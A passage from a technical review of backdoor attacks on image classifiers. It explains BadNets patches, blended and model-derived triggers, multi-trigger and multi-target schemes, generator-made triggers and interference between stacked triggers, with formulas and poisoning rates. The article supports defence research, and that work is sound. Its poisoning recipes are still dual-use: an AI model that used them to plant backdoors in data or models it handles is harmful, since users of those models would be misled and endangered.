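# Backdoor attacks on neural networks: from one fixed trigger to input-specific, multi-class Trojans

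## How a backdoor is planted with one fixed patch and one target class

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network. It appears only when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger, and the network otherwise works normally. For example, a traffic-sign classifier may be as accurate as any other but still label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a small yellow sticker appears on it. Many researchers use "Trojan" to mean the same thing. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) compares these attacks to Trojan programs in ordinary computing, which leave an infected machine working well while they send its owner's data to someone else.

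Research on these attacks began to grow rapidly in 2017. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) planted backdoors in a handwritten-digit classifier and a traffic-sign detector, and NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists it as the first backdoor poisoning attack. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) planted similar backdoors in face recognition systems, but assumed a much weaker attacker. Many later attacks are variations on the BadNets method, and most early defences were designed to stop a simplified version of it.

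### A classifier and its training

An image classifier is a function F that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Between input and output lie layers of artificial neurons. Each layer multiplies the outputs of the layer before it (the activations) by a table of weights W, adds constants b, and applies a simple nonlinear function φ:

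new activations = φ(W · old activations + b)

In a convolutional network, the usual type for images in 2017, the early layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a patch of colour.

The trainer collects images x with labels y, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights until the loss L(F(x), y), summed over the training set, is small. The loss measures how far the prediction F(x) is from the label y. The algorithm does not check the labels, so a wrong label affects the weights just as a correct one does. The user then tests the model on a validation set of labelled images that were not used in training.

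### What the attacker controls

Training a large network takes a lot of computing, so many users pay someone else to do it. Gu and colleagues mention that two days before a big conference deadline in 2017, the price of one Amazon machine with 16 graphics processors hit its ceiling of $144 an hour. In their main scenario, a user sends a training set and a description of the network to an outside trainer, who returns the weights. The user accepts the model if it reaches a certain accuracy on a private validation set. A dishonest trainer can change everything about the training except the architecture, which the user specified. He can add images, change labels, alter the learning rate, or set weights directly.

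In a related scenario, the user downloads a trained model from a public repository and adapts it to a new task, which is known as transfer learning. Gu and colleagues found 22 model entries in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular such repository, with no checksum, the short code that lets a user verify a downloaded file. Another model, with 49 stars and 24 comments, had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the comments mentioned the mismatch.

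Chen and colleagues assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the training data and can only add a few labelled images to the training set. Their example is an insider who helps collect photographs for a company's face-recognition badge system but has no access to the training code. The network must therefore learn the backdoor from the added images and their labels.

### Terms and measures

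The trigger function T turns a clean input x into a triggered input T(x). The target rule sets which class the model should output for T(x). In an all-to-one attack, this is the same class for every triggered input. In an all-to-all attack, it depends on the input's true class. For example, the model should classify a triggered 3 as a 4 and a triggered 4 as a 5.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that carries a trigger. Two other numbers describe the result of the attack, and Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define them much as they were defined in 2017.

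- Clean accuracy is the probability that F(x) = y for a test image x without a trigger.
- Attack success rate is the probability that F(T(x)) is the class that the target rule prescribes.

Neither number means much alone. A model that classifies every picture as "speed limit" has an attack success rate of 100% but is useless to the attacker, since no user would accept it. The success rate also depends on which images are tested. If the test includes images that already belong to the target class, a ten-class model that the trigger doesn't affect will still score around 10%. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) avoids this by counting only inputs whose true class differs from the target.

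### The patch formula

The BadNets trigger is a small pattern at a fixed place in the image. Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, write it in a form that much of the field uses:

T(x) = x(1 − m) + pm

Here p is the pattern and m is the mask, a grid of the same height and width as the image, and the multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Where m is 0, the image keeps its own pixel. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces it. Take a grey image of four by four pixels, with 0 for black and 255 for white, and a trigger that occupies the bottom right corner:

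```
 image x              mask m       pattern p            T(x)
 10  40  40  10       0 0 0 0      0   0   0   0        10  40  40  10
 20 200 210  20       0 0 0 0      0   0   0   0        20 200 210  20
 10 190 180   0       0 0 1 1      0   0 255   0        10 190 255   0
  0  20   0   0       0 0 1 1      0   0   0 255         0  20   0 255
```

The pixel in the third row and third column was 180. Its mask value is 1, so the formula gives 180 · 0 + 255 · 1 = 255. The pixel with value 200 in the second row has mask value 0, so it stays at 200 · 1 + 0 · 0 = 200. The formula leaves twelve of the sixteen pixels unchanged.

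Mask values between 0 and 1 make the pattern partly transparent. With 0.2 in place of 1, the same pixel becomes 180 · 0.8 + 255 · 0.2 = 195, a change a viewer could easily miss. The trigger is fixed in the sense that neither m nor p depends on x, so the attacker stamps the same pattern on every image, both in training and later in use.

To poison the data, the attacker stamps the patch onto copies of randomly chosen training images and labels the copies according to the target rule. Gu and colleagues add these copies to the original set. Nguyen and Tran instead replace each image, with a fixed probability, by its stamped copy. Training then runs as usual.

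### Why one network learns both behaviours

The loss on the mixed data is the sum of L(F(x), y) over the clean images and L(F(T(x)), t) over the stamped ones, where t is the attacker's label. Training lowers this total, and the easiest way to do so is to learn to output y for clean images and t for stamped ones, provided the network can tell the two kinds of image apart.

Gu and colleagues describe what a backdoored network has to compute as three parts: a network that does the intended task, a second network that detects the trigger, and a final stage that outputs the attacker's class if the trigger is detected and the first network's answer otherwise. The attacker cannot add these parts because the user fixed the architecture. However, they found that ordinary training could encode all three functions in the weights of a network designed only for the intended task.

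A small example shows how a classifier can contain a backdoor without changing its predictions on clean images. Suppose it computes a weighted sum of the pixels and answers "yes" if the sum is positive, and suppose the corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every clean image. The weight on that pixel is multiplied by 0, so it doesn't affect clean predictions. If clean images have sums between −3 and 3 and training puts a weight of 10 on the corner pixel, setting that pixel to 1 raises every sum to between 7 and 13, and the answer is always "yes". In the BadNets experiment, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used was dark in all the original digit images.

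Manoj and Blum proved theorems about this for two-class problems and a learner that minimises its training error. If the clean data occupy only some of the directions in the input space, the attacker can use an empty direction, and the learner ends up "learning two classifiers in one". If the input has far more dimensions than the data use, a random direction usually works, so the attacker doesn't need to know the data. They call this spare room the memorization capacity of a learning problem, and they show that problems with none cannot be attacked this way. Large networks have a great deal of it. Jin and colleagues make the same point less formally, tracing the vulnerability to neurons with no clear function in the honest task.

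Their theorem implies that the number of poisoned examples the attack needs depends on how complex the class of possible classifiers is and how reliable the attacker wants the backdoor to be, but not on the amount of clean data. The necessary poisoning rate therefore falls towards zero as the clean set grows. The theorem does not strictly cover deep networks, but its conclusion seems to hold for them in practice. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) cites successful attacks on web-scale datasets with about 100 poisoned examples.

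Manoj and Blum also found a case that favours the defender. If the trigger is small compared with the gap between the two classes, and training accepts only solutions that keep a wide gap, then no acceptable solution fits the poisoned training set. The defender can detect the poisoning from this failure. Standard network training does not require a wide gap, and it fits the poisoned examples along with the clean ones.

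Validation misses a backdoor because the validation set contains only clean images, so it doesn't test the network on T(x). In the toy example above, the clean predictions are identical before and after the attack, so even an infinitely large clean test set would show no difference. A user who suspected a backdoor would have to test with the trigger, which only the attacker knows.

### How backdoors differ from adversarial examples

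A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained network misclassifies it. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models. The attacker finds the weakness after training, by calculation, and has to accept whatever perturbation results, which usually works on only one image. A backdoor attacker interferes with the training itself and can choose the trigger. He can pick a yellow Post-it note because it will attract little attention on a street sign, and training then makes the note effective on signs that he has never seen and that were not in the training data.

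Backdoors also differ from natural adversarial examples in who can use them. Defences such as *Neural Cleanse* can search for triggers, but an ordinary user is unlikely to find one by chance, and Chen and colleagues compare the trigger to a password. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) goes further with a cryptographic construction in which only the holder of a secret key can produce the inputs that activate the backdoor. The changes to the input are also much smaller. For an input with d values, they grow roughly as d to the power ε, for some small ε, compared with the square root of d for natural adversarial examples. With a million values and ε = 0.1, that is about 4 compared with 1,000, ignoring constants.

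Backdoors can still be hard to distinguish from weaknesses that nobody planted. Some adversarial perturbations are universal and fool a network on many images at once. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patches that behave like triggers in downloaded models whose training data nobody had poisoned. Khaddaj and colleagues note that a classifier trained on the ordinary ImageNet collection tends to predict "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is pasted into a photograph, whatever else the photograph shows. On another standard dataset, adding antlers to an animal or a vehicle pushes the prediction towards "deer". So a defender who finds a small pattern that sends every image to one class has found a vulnerability, but not proof that anyone planted it.

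### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network that classifies 99.5% of them correctly. They tried two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the bottom right corner of the image.

In the simpler type of attack, the attacker wants the network to read a triggered digit i as a digit j. BadNets tested all 90 ordered pairs of different digits, using the single-pixel trigger. In every case, the network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images, so the attack success rate was at least 99.91%. The error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of the network without a backdoor, and in some cases slightly lower. Each attack had one source digit and one target digit, so it was narrower than the all-to-one attack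 that later papers treat as the standard BadNets setting.

In the all-to-all attack, the network must label a triggered digit as the next digit up, so it still has to identify the digit rather than return a constant whenever it detects the bright corner. The average error was 0.56% on triggered images and 0.48% on clean images, compared with 0.50% on clean images for a network without the backdoor.

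As the share of stamped images in the training set increased, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose slowly. Gu and colleagues report that the attack worked when stamped images made up 10% of the set. An attacker who runs the whole training process can easily add that many, but it would be a lot for an insider to smuggle in.

The second experiment used a traffic-sign detector trained on 8,612 American images to distinguish stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The attacked networks classified between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean images was 89.3% with the yellow square, 87.1% with the bomb and 90.2% with the flower, compared with 90.0% for the network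 without a backdoor.

Those averages make the attack look a little harder to detect than it was. With the bomb trigger, clean accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a user who checked each class separately might well have noticed. With the flower trigger, it fell much less, to 84.7%.

Gu and colleagues also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The attacked network labelled the photographed sign a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test used only one photograph of one sign, but it showed that a trigger added digitally during training can work as a physical object.

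Another version of the attack had no single target class. The attacker gave each training sign with the trigger a random wrong label, and the network's accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 1.3%. A network without the backdoor classified 82.0% of the same images correctly, so the sticker alone lowered accuracy only a little.

In the digit reader, some first-layer filters had become detectors for the trigger's bright pixels. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters, perhaps because the signs, and the stickers on them, appear at many sizes and angles. Instead, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present, while the other neurons hardly reacted to it. A family of defences builds on this observation by trying to find such neurons and remove them.

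In the last experiment, a user downloads the attacked American model, keeps its convolutional layers, and retrains the remaining three layers from scratch on clean pictures of five classes of Swedish signs. The detector neurons also explain the outcome here, because they are in the layers the user keeps and still fire at the sticker. Gu and colleagues then strengthened the effect by multiplying the weights leading into those neurons by a factor k before publishing the American model.

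| Network after retraining on Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the attacked network, k = 1 | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| From the attacked network, k = 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| From the attacked network, k = 100 | 59.4% | 30.8% |

Without strengthening, the sticker lowered the attacked network's accuracy by about 13 points and the honest network's by between 2 and 3. With k = 20, the attacked network's accuracy on signs with the sticker was 25 points below the honest network's, but it also lost some accuracy on clean signs. The backdoor survived only in part, because the network still tended to make mistakes when the sticker was there, but the attacker could no longer determine which mistake it would make.

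### Blended triggers and triggers made from the model

Chen and colleagues had to make do with a handful of images, and they wanted triggers that a person looking through the training data would overlook. Their blended trigger mixes a key image k into the whole photograph:

T(x) = αk + (1 − α)x

Chen and colleagues used the patch formula with a mask that equals α everywhere, which blends the trigger, or key, into the whole image. The key was either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a picture of random noise. They set α lower in training than in use, because a faint key in the training images avoids notice and a stronger one later makes the backdoor more reliable. With the noise pattern at α = 0.2 in training and 0.5 in use, 115 poisoned photographs gave an attack success rate of 97.43%. The poisoned photographs made up roughly one in 5,000 of the full dataset, which held around 600,000 photographs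 of 1,283 people. Clean accuracy was 97.82%, practically the same as for a model trained without the poisoned images.

Accessories can also serve as triggers. When 57 training photographs showed people in digitally added purple sunglasses, the network identified about 90% of faces wearing those sunglasses as the chosen person. Other sunglasses had a 0% success rate in every test. The choice of trigger also affected the success rate. Blending a large pair of black-framed glasses faintly into the same number of training images gave a success rate of only 7.25%, possibly because thin frames change fewer pixels than dark lenses.

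Real glasses gave mixed results when five volunteers wore them in front of a camera. For two volunteers, 40 poisoned images with real sunglasses were enough for a 100% success rate, but for the other three the rate stayed below 100% even with 200 images.

One attack hardly has a trigger in the usual sense. The attacker takes a single photograph of a face, makes five slightly noisy copies, and labels them as another person. In ten repetitions with different faces, the network accepted the photographed face as the other person every time.

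*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues; Purdue technical report, 2017; security conference, 2018) describes another early attack, in which the attacker downloads a published network, changes it and publishes it again. The attacker has the weights but none of the training data. Stamping an arbitrary logo on some substitute images and retraining did not work well, because such a logo affects many neurons slightly and none strongly. Retraining would have to change so many weights to turn that weak signal into a reliable output that the network's normal behaviour would suffer.

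Liu and colleagues therefore reverse the order and fit the trigger to the network. The attacker chooses only the trigger's outline, for instance the shape of an apple, and a neuron with strong connections to the layer before it. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the colours inside the outline until that neuron responds strongly; in their example, its value rises from 0.1 to 10. A similar procedure generates images to replace the missing training data. For each class, it starts from a neutral image, such as an average of many faces, and alters it until the network assigns it to that class with high confidence. The resulting images seldom look like the person the class represents, but retraining on them helps the network keep performing its original task. Finally, the attacker retrains the later layers on clean copies of these images with their original labels and on copies stamped with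 the trigger and given the target label.

The attack took minutes to hours on a laptop. It was tested on networks that recognize faces, speech and age, judge the attitude of a sentence, and steer a simulated car. It added an average of 2.35% to the error on clean data, and about 97% of stamped inputs activated the backdoor. The trigger is still fixed, like a BadNets sticker. The attacker computes it once from the model and then puts the same stamp on every input.

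### The model that defenders adopted

Gu and colleagues defined backdoors more broadly than their experiments might suggest. A trigger is any secret property of the input, represented by a function that returns 1 for inputs that have the property and 0 for the rest. The attacker's target class is also a function of the input. The definition doesn't require a patch, a fixed location or a single target, and their tests included the all-to-all attack on digits.

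Nguyen and Tran, reviewing the field in 2020, wrote that every attack up to then had used triggers that did not depend on the input image, and the usual target was one class. *Neural Cleanse*, an influential early defence by Wang, Yao and colleagues, builds on this practice. It defines a backdoor as something that sends arbitrary inputs to the same target label, and it assumes that most labels in an attacked model are free of backdoors. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, by Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), derives theoretical bounds on how well an attack can do when its trigger is constant. As late as 2025, NIST noted that most countermeasures had been designed for fixed trigger patterns.

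Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, to a learning algorithm, a trigger is the same kind of feature as a hat or a background. To demonstrate this, they pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet without changing any labels. In a model trained on the altered data, adding a hat to any other object pushed the prediction towards "cat". Defenders therefore have to assume something about how a planted feature looks or acts in order to tell it apart from the natural ones.

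The basic attack uses the same patch as the trigger for every input and has a single target class. Later attackers asked whether the trigger could instead depend on the input, and whether the target could vary, either with the input's true class or at the attacker's choice.

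## Several fixed triggers in one model

*Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Wen and colleagues, 2020) points out that a defender who obtains one image stamped with a single fixed trigger can cut out the trigger, build a training set with it, and retrain the model until the trigger stops working. An attacker may also need more than one target class. *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical company where face recognition opens the office doors. A thief who wants documents from several managers' offices has to pass as each of those managers.

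The simplest way round both problems is to keep the triggers fixed but plant more of them. The attacker prepares several trigger functions T₁, T₂ and so on, stamps a different batch of training images with each, and labels each batch as he likes. A review from the same period, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), distinguishes models in which all the triggers lead to one label from models in which each trigger has its own label. Other attacks connect triggers and targets in more elaborate ways. If F is the backdoored network and y the true class of image x, the main arrangements are:

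- Many triggers for one target: F(Tₖ(x)) = t for every k.
- One trigger per target: F(Tₖ(x)) = tₖ, with a different class for each k.
- Several interchangeable triggers per target: F(Tₖⱼ(x)) = tₖ, whichever of the M triggers j the attacker uses.
- Triggers that work only in combination: the network outputs t when all N triggers are present, and y when any of them is missing.

A model with many triggers for one target label is the easiest of these to build. Wang, Yao and colleagues planted nine triggers for one label in a single model when they tested *Neural Cleanse*.

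### One trigger for each target

The One-to-N attack, which Xue, He and colleagues published in 2020, uses one pattern at different intensities as several triggers. The attacker changes the pixels in a small square at the bottom right of the image, and the strength of the change determines which target class the model predicts. For example, brightening the square slightly could make the model predict "speed limit", while brightening it strongly could make it predict "no entry". The attacker needs access to the training data but not to the training process.

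Hou and colleagues tested the attack with four targets at once. They had no access to the original code, so they wrote their own version, whose settings may differ. The attack success rate was 99.61% on MNIST, 88.20% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, 87.35% on CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training photographs in ten classes) and 76.34% on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. MNIST's handwritten digits were probably easiest because their corners are black, so the network can detect the strength of the change directly, whereas the corner of a photograph already has some brightness. When Hou and colleagues shrank the CIFAR-10 images and padded them back to their original size, which moves the square, the success rate fell to 12.91%.

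With separate patterns, the model doesn't have to tell different strengths of a trigger apart. Xue, Ni and colleagues (2022), in *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks*, hid triggers in the red, green and blue channels of a colour image, with a different target class for each channel. They called this an N-to-N attack. The trigger is a two-byte message. To hide it, the attacker divides a channel into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. The attacker stores the bits of the message in blocks where the values are small, then converts the blocks back into pixels, leaving a change that viewers don't notice.

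This attacker can also only poison the data. With a poisoning rate of 10%, the average success rates on CIFAR-10 were 93.04% for the red channel, 95.09% for green and 93.95% for blue. On ten classes from TinyImageNet, which has somewhat larger photographs, the rates were between 91% and 94%. Clean accuracy fell by a little over one percentage point on both datasets.

### Triggers that work only together

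The 2020 work on One-to-N also introduced its counterpart, N-to-One, in which the backdoor is meant to activate only when all N triggers are present. Someone who finds and tests just one trigger should therefore see nothing unusual.

The version Xue and colleagues built in 2022 uses the same three colour channels. For each chosen image, the attacker makes three copies, hides a trigger in a different channel of each, and gives all three copies the same target label. No training image contains all three triggers, which are combined only in the attack.

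The method works because the triggers' effects add up. Suppose the target class starts 10 points behind the true class and each trigger adds 4 points to the target's score. One trigger leaves the target 6 points behind and two leave it 2 points behind, but three put it 2 points ahead. The attacker has to poison just enough images for the network to learn a weak link between each trigger and the target. With more poisoned images, each trigger might add 11 points, and any one of them would be enough.

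The attack succeeded more often with all the triggers present than with only one. On CIFAR-10, all three triggers together succeeded on 90.22% of images, and a single trigger on about 25%. On TinyImageNet, the rates were 89.53% and about 23%. With only two channels, the pair succeeded on 86.65% of CIFAR-10 images and either trigger alone on about 14%. In further tests with longer hidden messages, raising the poisoning rate from 1% to 5% increased the success rate of the full combination from 22.78% to 98.22%, but it also increased that of a single trigger from 12.78% to 70.56%. Xue and colleagues chose a poisoning rate of 3%, where the success rates were 80.56% and 39.44%.

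N-to-One therefore only partly meets its definition, which requires all N triggers together to activate the backdoor, because a single trigger can also have some effect. At least with this training method, the attacker cannot make the full combination very reliable while keeping the effect of each trigger alone very small. The training set contains no images that carry a single trigger and keep their true label, so the network is never trained to ignore one trigger on its own.

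### Interchangeable triggers for several targets

The M-to-N attack gives each of N target classes M triggers, any one of which makes the model predict that class. A defender who finds and disables one trigger still has to deal with the rest. Hou and colleagues planted up to fifty triggers in one model, ten for each of five target classes. Their attacker has the whole training set but doesn't know the network's architecture, loss function or training algorithm.

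The triggers are ordinary pictures. For each target class, the attacker picks M training images that belong to it, turns them grey, and hides them in images from other classes. If the target is "ship", the triggers are ten faint photographs of ships. Three networks, which the attacker trains beforehand, do the hiding:

1. An embedding network takes the carrier image and the grey trigger and produces the poisoned image. Its loss penalises visible differences from the carrier, but also penalises the loss of the trigger's features.
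2. A recovery network tries to extract the trigger again. If it succeeds, the trigger is really in the image.
3. A discriminator tries to tell poisoned images from clean ones, which pushes the embedding network to leave fewer traces.

The embedding network adapts its output to the carrier image, so the pixels it changes differ from image to image. The hidden content still comes from a list of M × N pictures that the attacker prepared in advance.

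Hou and colleagues report that poisoning 2% of the training set is enough for the attack to work. With all fifty triggers, the success rate was 95.49% or 98.51% on MNIST, depending on the network, and between 99.7% and 99.9% on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. On the ImageNet subset they used at most two triggers per class, and two triggers for each of five classes gave 98.80%. Accuracy on clean inputs was usually within about one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's. These success rates are averages over all the triggers in a model, so a few triggers could be weaker, though an average of 99.8% limits how weak any of them can be.

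RobNet, which Gong, Chen and colleagues (2021) present in *Defense-Resistant Backdoor Attacks against Deep Neural Networks in Outsourced Cloud Environment*, assumes a much stronger attacker, a dishonest cloud provider who trains the whole model for a customer, as in the main BadNets scenario. The provider computes the triggers from neurons with large weights and activations, much as Liu and colleagues did in their Trojaning attack. The provider also stamps each trigger at several locations during training, so that the backdoor still works if a physical sticker is slightly out of place.

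RobNet's triggers can share one target or have different ones. Gong and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10 and found that it had a higher success rate than two earlier attacks, BadNets and Hidden Backdoors. RobNet has one advantage in this comparison, because a provider who runs the training can fit the triggers to the model, while BadNets uses the same patch for every model.

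### Patches drawn at random or generated from noise

Triggers on a finite list can still leak one at a time. Salem and colleagues therefore trained models to accept new triggers that the attacker creates for each use. They kept the patch formula but let the pattern p and the position of the mask m vary.

In the random backdoor of Salem and colleagues, the attacker fills a small square with random pixel values and places it at one of a few permitted positions, four in most of the experiments. Each poisoned training image gets new random values, so the network can't memorise a pattern and presumably learns to react to any noisy square in one of those positions. The success rate was 100% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that the researchers sorted into eight classes.

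The same squares can trigger different target classes depending on their position. The attacker divides the image into non-overlapping regions and assigns one to each class. A noisy square in the top left corner might trigger "airplane" and one beside it "bird", whatever the noise looks like. Salem and colleagues made every class a target in this way. The success rate stayed at about 100%, with a clean accuracy of 92% on CIFAR-10, compared with 92.4% for a model without a backdoor.

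The backdoor generating network (BaN) replaces random noise, which is not necessarily the best trigger for a given model, with patterns that a small second network generates. The attacker trains this generator together with the classifier. In each round, the attacker first computes the classifier's loss on clean images. The attacker then feeds random numbers z into the generator, stamps the resulting patterns on images, and computes a second loss that measures how often the classifier misses the target. The classifier is trained on both losses and the generator only on the second, so the generator learns to produce patterns that the classifier can easily recognise while the classifier learns to recognise them.

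BaN also reached about 100% on all three datasets, but on MNIST its triggers looked nearly identical because nothing in the loss rewarded variety. Salem and colleagues got distinct patterns by ending the generator with a dropout layer, which switches off randomly chosen outputs. With several target classes, BaN still needs a separate region for each, since its patterns don't encode a label.

The conditional version, c-BaN, removes this restriction by giving the generator the desired label as a second input. The generator produces a pattern for that label, so triggers for different classes can share the same positions. The attacker can then make the model assign any image to any class, which the later *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) also allows. The success rate was again close to 100%, with a clean accuracy of 92% on CIFAR-10.

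The three methods differ in where the pattern comes from:

| Method | Pattern | What selects the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random backdoor | random pixels | position |
| BaN | g(z) | position |
| c-BaN | g(z, label) | pattern |

The image x does not appear in the middle column because the generator g does not take it as input and the attacker chooses the position without looking at it. The patches therefore vary from use to use but are not input-specific. Two identical photographs can carry different triggers, and a trigger made for one photograph works just as well on another. Nguyen and Tran, in the same year, fed the image into the generator. Salem and colleagues see an advantage in leaving it out, because if a defender learns to block one stamped image, the attacker can stamp the same image again with a new patch. A square patch can also be printed and stuck on an object.

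Salem and colleagues mainly consider an attacker who controls the training. The joint version needs a lot of poisoned data. On MNIST, c-BaN worked perfectly when 30% of the data carried triggers, but less well below that. An attacker who can only poison the data has to train the generator beforehand on their own model. Salem and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 photographs, converted the coloured patterns to grey, and used them to poison MNIST. Poisoning about 10% of the data was enough for a 100% success rate.

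A later paper, *SFIBA* (2025), states that earlier attacks could not target all classes at once if the attacker controlled only the training data. The c-BaN result on digits looks like a counterexample, although it relied on visible squares and a high poisoning rate. SFIBA also confines each class's trigger to its own region of the image, but it hides the triggers by inserting them through a frequency transform.

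### Ten triggers from different attackers

The attacks described so far each have one attacker, who can choose triggers that don't interfere with each other. A large dataset scraped from the web might instead contain triggers from several attackers who don't know about each other. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, studied this case with ten published triggers, including a single bright pixel, the BadNets patch, Chen and colleagues' blended image and the trigger from Liu and colleagues' Trojaning attack. The list also includes Nguyen and Tran's input-specific trigger, under the name Dynamic, and WaNet, which bends the image slightly, so not all ten are fixed.

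Their definition covers most of the attacks above. If K triggers are in use, and Dₖ is the set of images stamped with trigger Tₖ together with their new labels, the training set is

D = D_clean ∪ D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ … ∪ D_K

and the poisoning rate is (|D₁| + … + |D_K|) / |D|. The training loss becomes one term for the clean task plus K terms for the backdoors, which the network learns side by side. Li and colleagues then combined the triggers in three ways.

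In parallel poisoning, each attacker stamps a trigger on their own images, and the network trains on all the data at once. When ten triggers shared a target and each poisoned 1% of the training data, their average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 97.95%. Ten separate models, each with one trigger and a poisoning rate of 10%, averaged 97.96%, so each trigger worked almost as well with a tenth of the poisoned examples. The ten-trigger model's clean accuracy was 92.88%, compared with an average of 93.11% for the single-trigger models.

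In sequential poisoning, each attacker trains the previous attacker's model further on newly poisoned images. This can happen when users download a model, adapt it and pass it on. In this setting, newer triggers tended to overwrite older ones. The single-pixel trigger's success rate fell from 91.85% to 40.95% after the model was trained on the BadNets patch, and to 2.48% after it was trained on the Trojan trigger.

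Some triggers also activated backdoors that other triggers had planted. The Trojan, blended and Dynamic triggers each activated the BadNets backdoor on 100% of images, as did its own patch. The Trojan trigger activated the Dynamic backdoor on 93.66% of images, and the Dynamic trigger activated the Trojan backdoor on 79.18%. A later attack could also revive an earlier one. The BadNets backdoor's success rate had dropped to 45% but returned to 100% when the Dynamic trigger was added to the model. Li and colleagues suggest, as ideas for future theory, that triggers with similar pixel patterns may use the same neurons and that traces of a suppressed backdoor may remain in the weights. They added the triggers in only one order, so it is hard to tell how much a trigger's survival depended on its strength and how much on when it was added.

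In hybrid poisoning, a single attacker stacks several triggers on the same image. At each step, the new trigger gets a weight of 0.25 and the image so far gets 0.75. After four steps, the last trigger has a weight of 0.25, the first about 0.11 (0.25 · 0.75³), and the original image about 0.32. This is probably why triggers applied early sometimes lost their effect.

A stack of the BadNets, Dynamic, WaNet and Nash triggers (Nash is a photographic colour filter) had a success rate of at least 90%. As in N-to-One, individual triggers also had some effect alone. Early in training, Nash succeeded on 96.70% of images and WaNet on 45.81%. By the end, these rates had fallen to 52.86% and 21.37%, so the network seems to have learned to respond more specifically to the full stack.

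### What limits the number of triggers

Each trigger needs its own poisoned training examples. Li and colleagues measured the success rate of the ten parallel triggers on CIFAR-10 as the total poisoning rate fell. The table gives the average over all ten triggers and four network architectures, along with how many of the 50,000 training images carried each trigger.

| Total poisoning rate | Images per trigger | One shared target | All-to-all (next class) | Random targets |
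|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 98.50% | 88.04% | 86.40% |
| 1% | 50 | 82.93% | 38.43% | 65.67% |
| 0.5% | 25 | 63.99% | 15.39% | 41.16% |
| 0.2% | 10 | 33.25% | 2.97% | 23.28% |

The success rate drops most under the all-to-all rule, because the network has to learn ten different outputs for each trigger from the same few images. Success also varies greatly between triggers. With ten images per trigger and a shared target, the Dynamic trigger still succeeded on 90.28% of images, the blended one on 52.38%, and a smooth, barely visible pattern on 1.81%. The ranking changed somewhat with larger images. On 20 ImageNet classes with a shared target and a poisoning rate of 1%, three patterns that cover the whole image averaged between 53% and 65%, while the two small patches stayed below 8%.

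Similar triggers can also interfere with each other, and more examples do not always prevent this. The ten triggers included the BadNets checkerboard and a slightly perturbed copy of it. With a shared target and a 10% poisoning rate, both had success rates above 99%. With random targets, the checkerboard fell to 51.61% and its copy to 41.76%, even though each still had 500 images. These rates add up to about 93%, roughly as expected if the network did not distinguish the two patterns and split the images between their labels. Most of the other triggers stayed near or above 90%.

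The number of usable positions is also limited. Salem and colleagues increased c-BaN's permitted positions from 4 to 16 without any loss, but when they allowed the patch anywhere in the image, the success rate and clean accuracy both dropped significantly. On MNIST, a patch of 5 × 5 pixels worked perfectly, but smaller ones caused similar problems.

The M-to-N attack's fifty triggers are in effect five groups of related features, which is why the attack appears to escape these limits. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the triggers would share 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, or 20 each, a number at which most of Li and colleagues' triggers did poorly. But the ten triggers for "ship" all show ships, so every example of one helps the network learn the others, and the network has already learned from the clean data what a ship looks like.

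An attacker who wants 1,000 unrelated triggers, one for each ImageNet class, would need 50,000 poisoned images at 50 per trigger, and the network would have to tell all 1,000 patterns apart.

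## Triggers computed from each input

In most of the attacks so far, the attacker produces triggers without looking at the image, so a trigger cut out of one stamped image also works on others. Nguyen and Tran's 2020 attack instead uses a small secret neural network g, the generator, which takes an image x and returns a trigger made for that image. Recovering the trigger from one photograph therefore gives a defender little help in predicting the trigger for the next.

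The attack, known as the Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor, still uses the patch formula, but the mask m and the pattern p now depend on x:

g(x) = (m, p)

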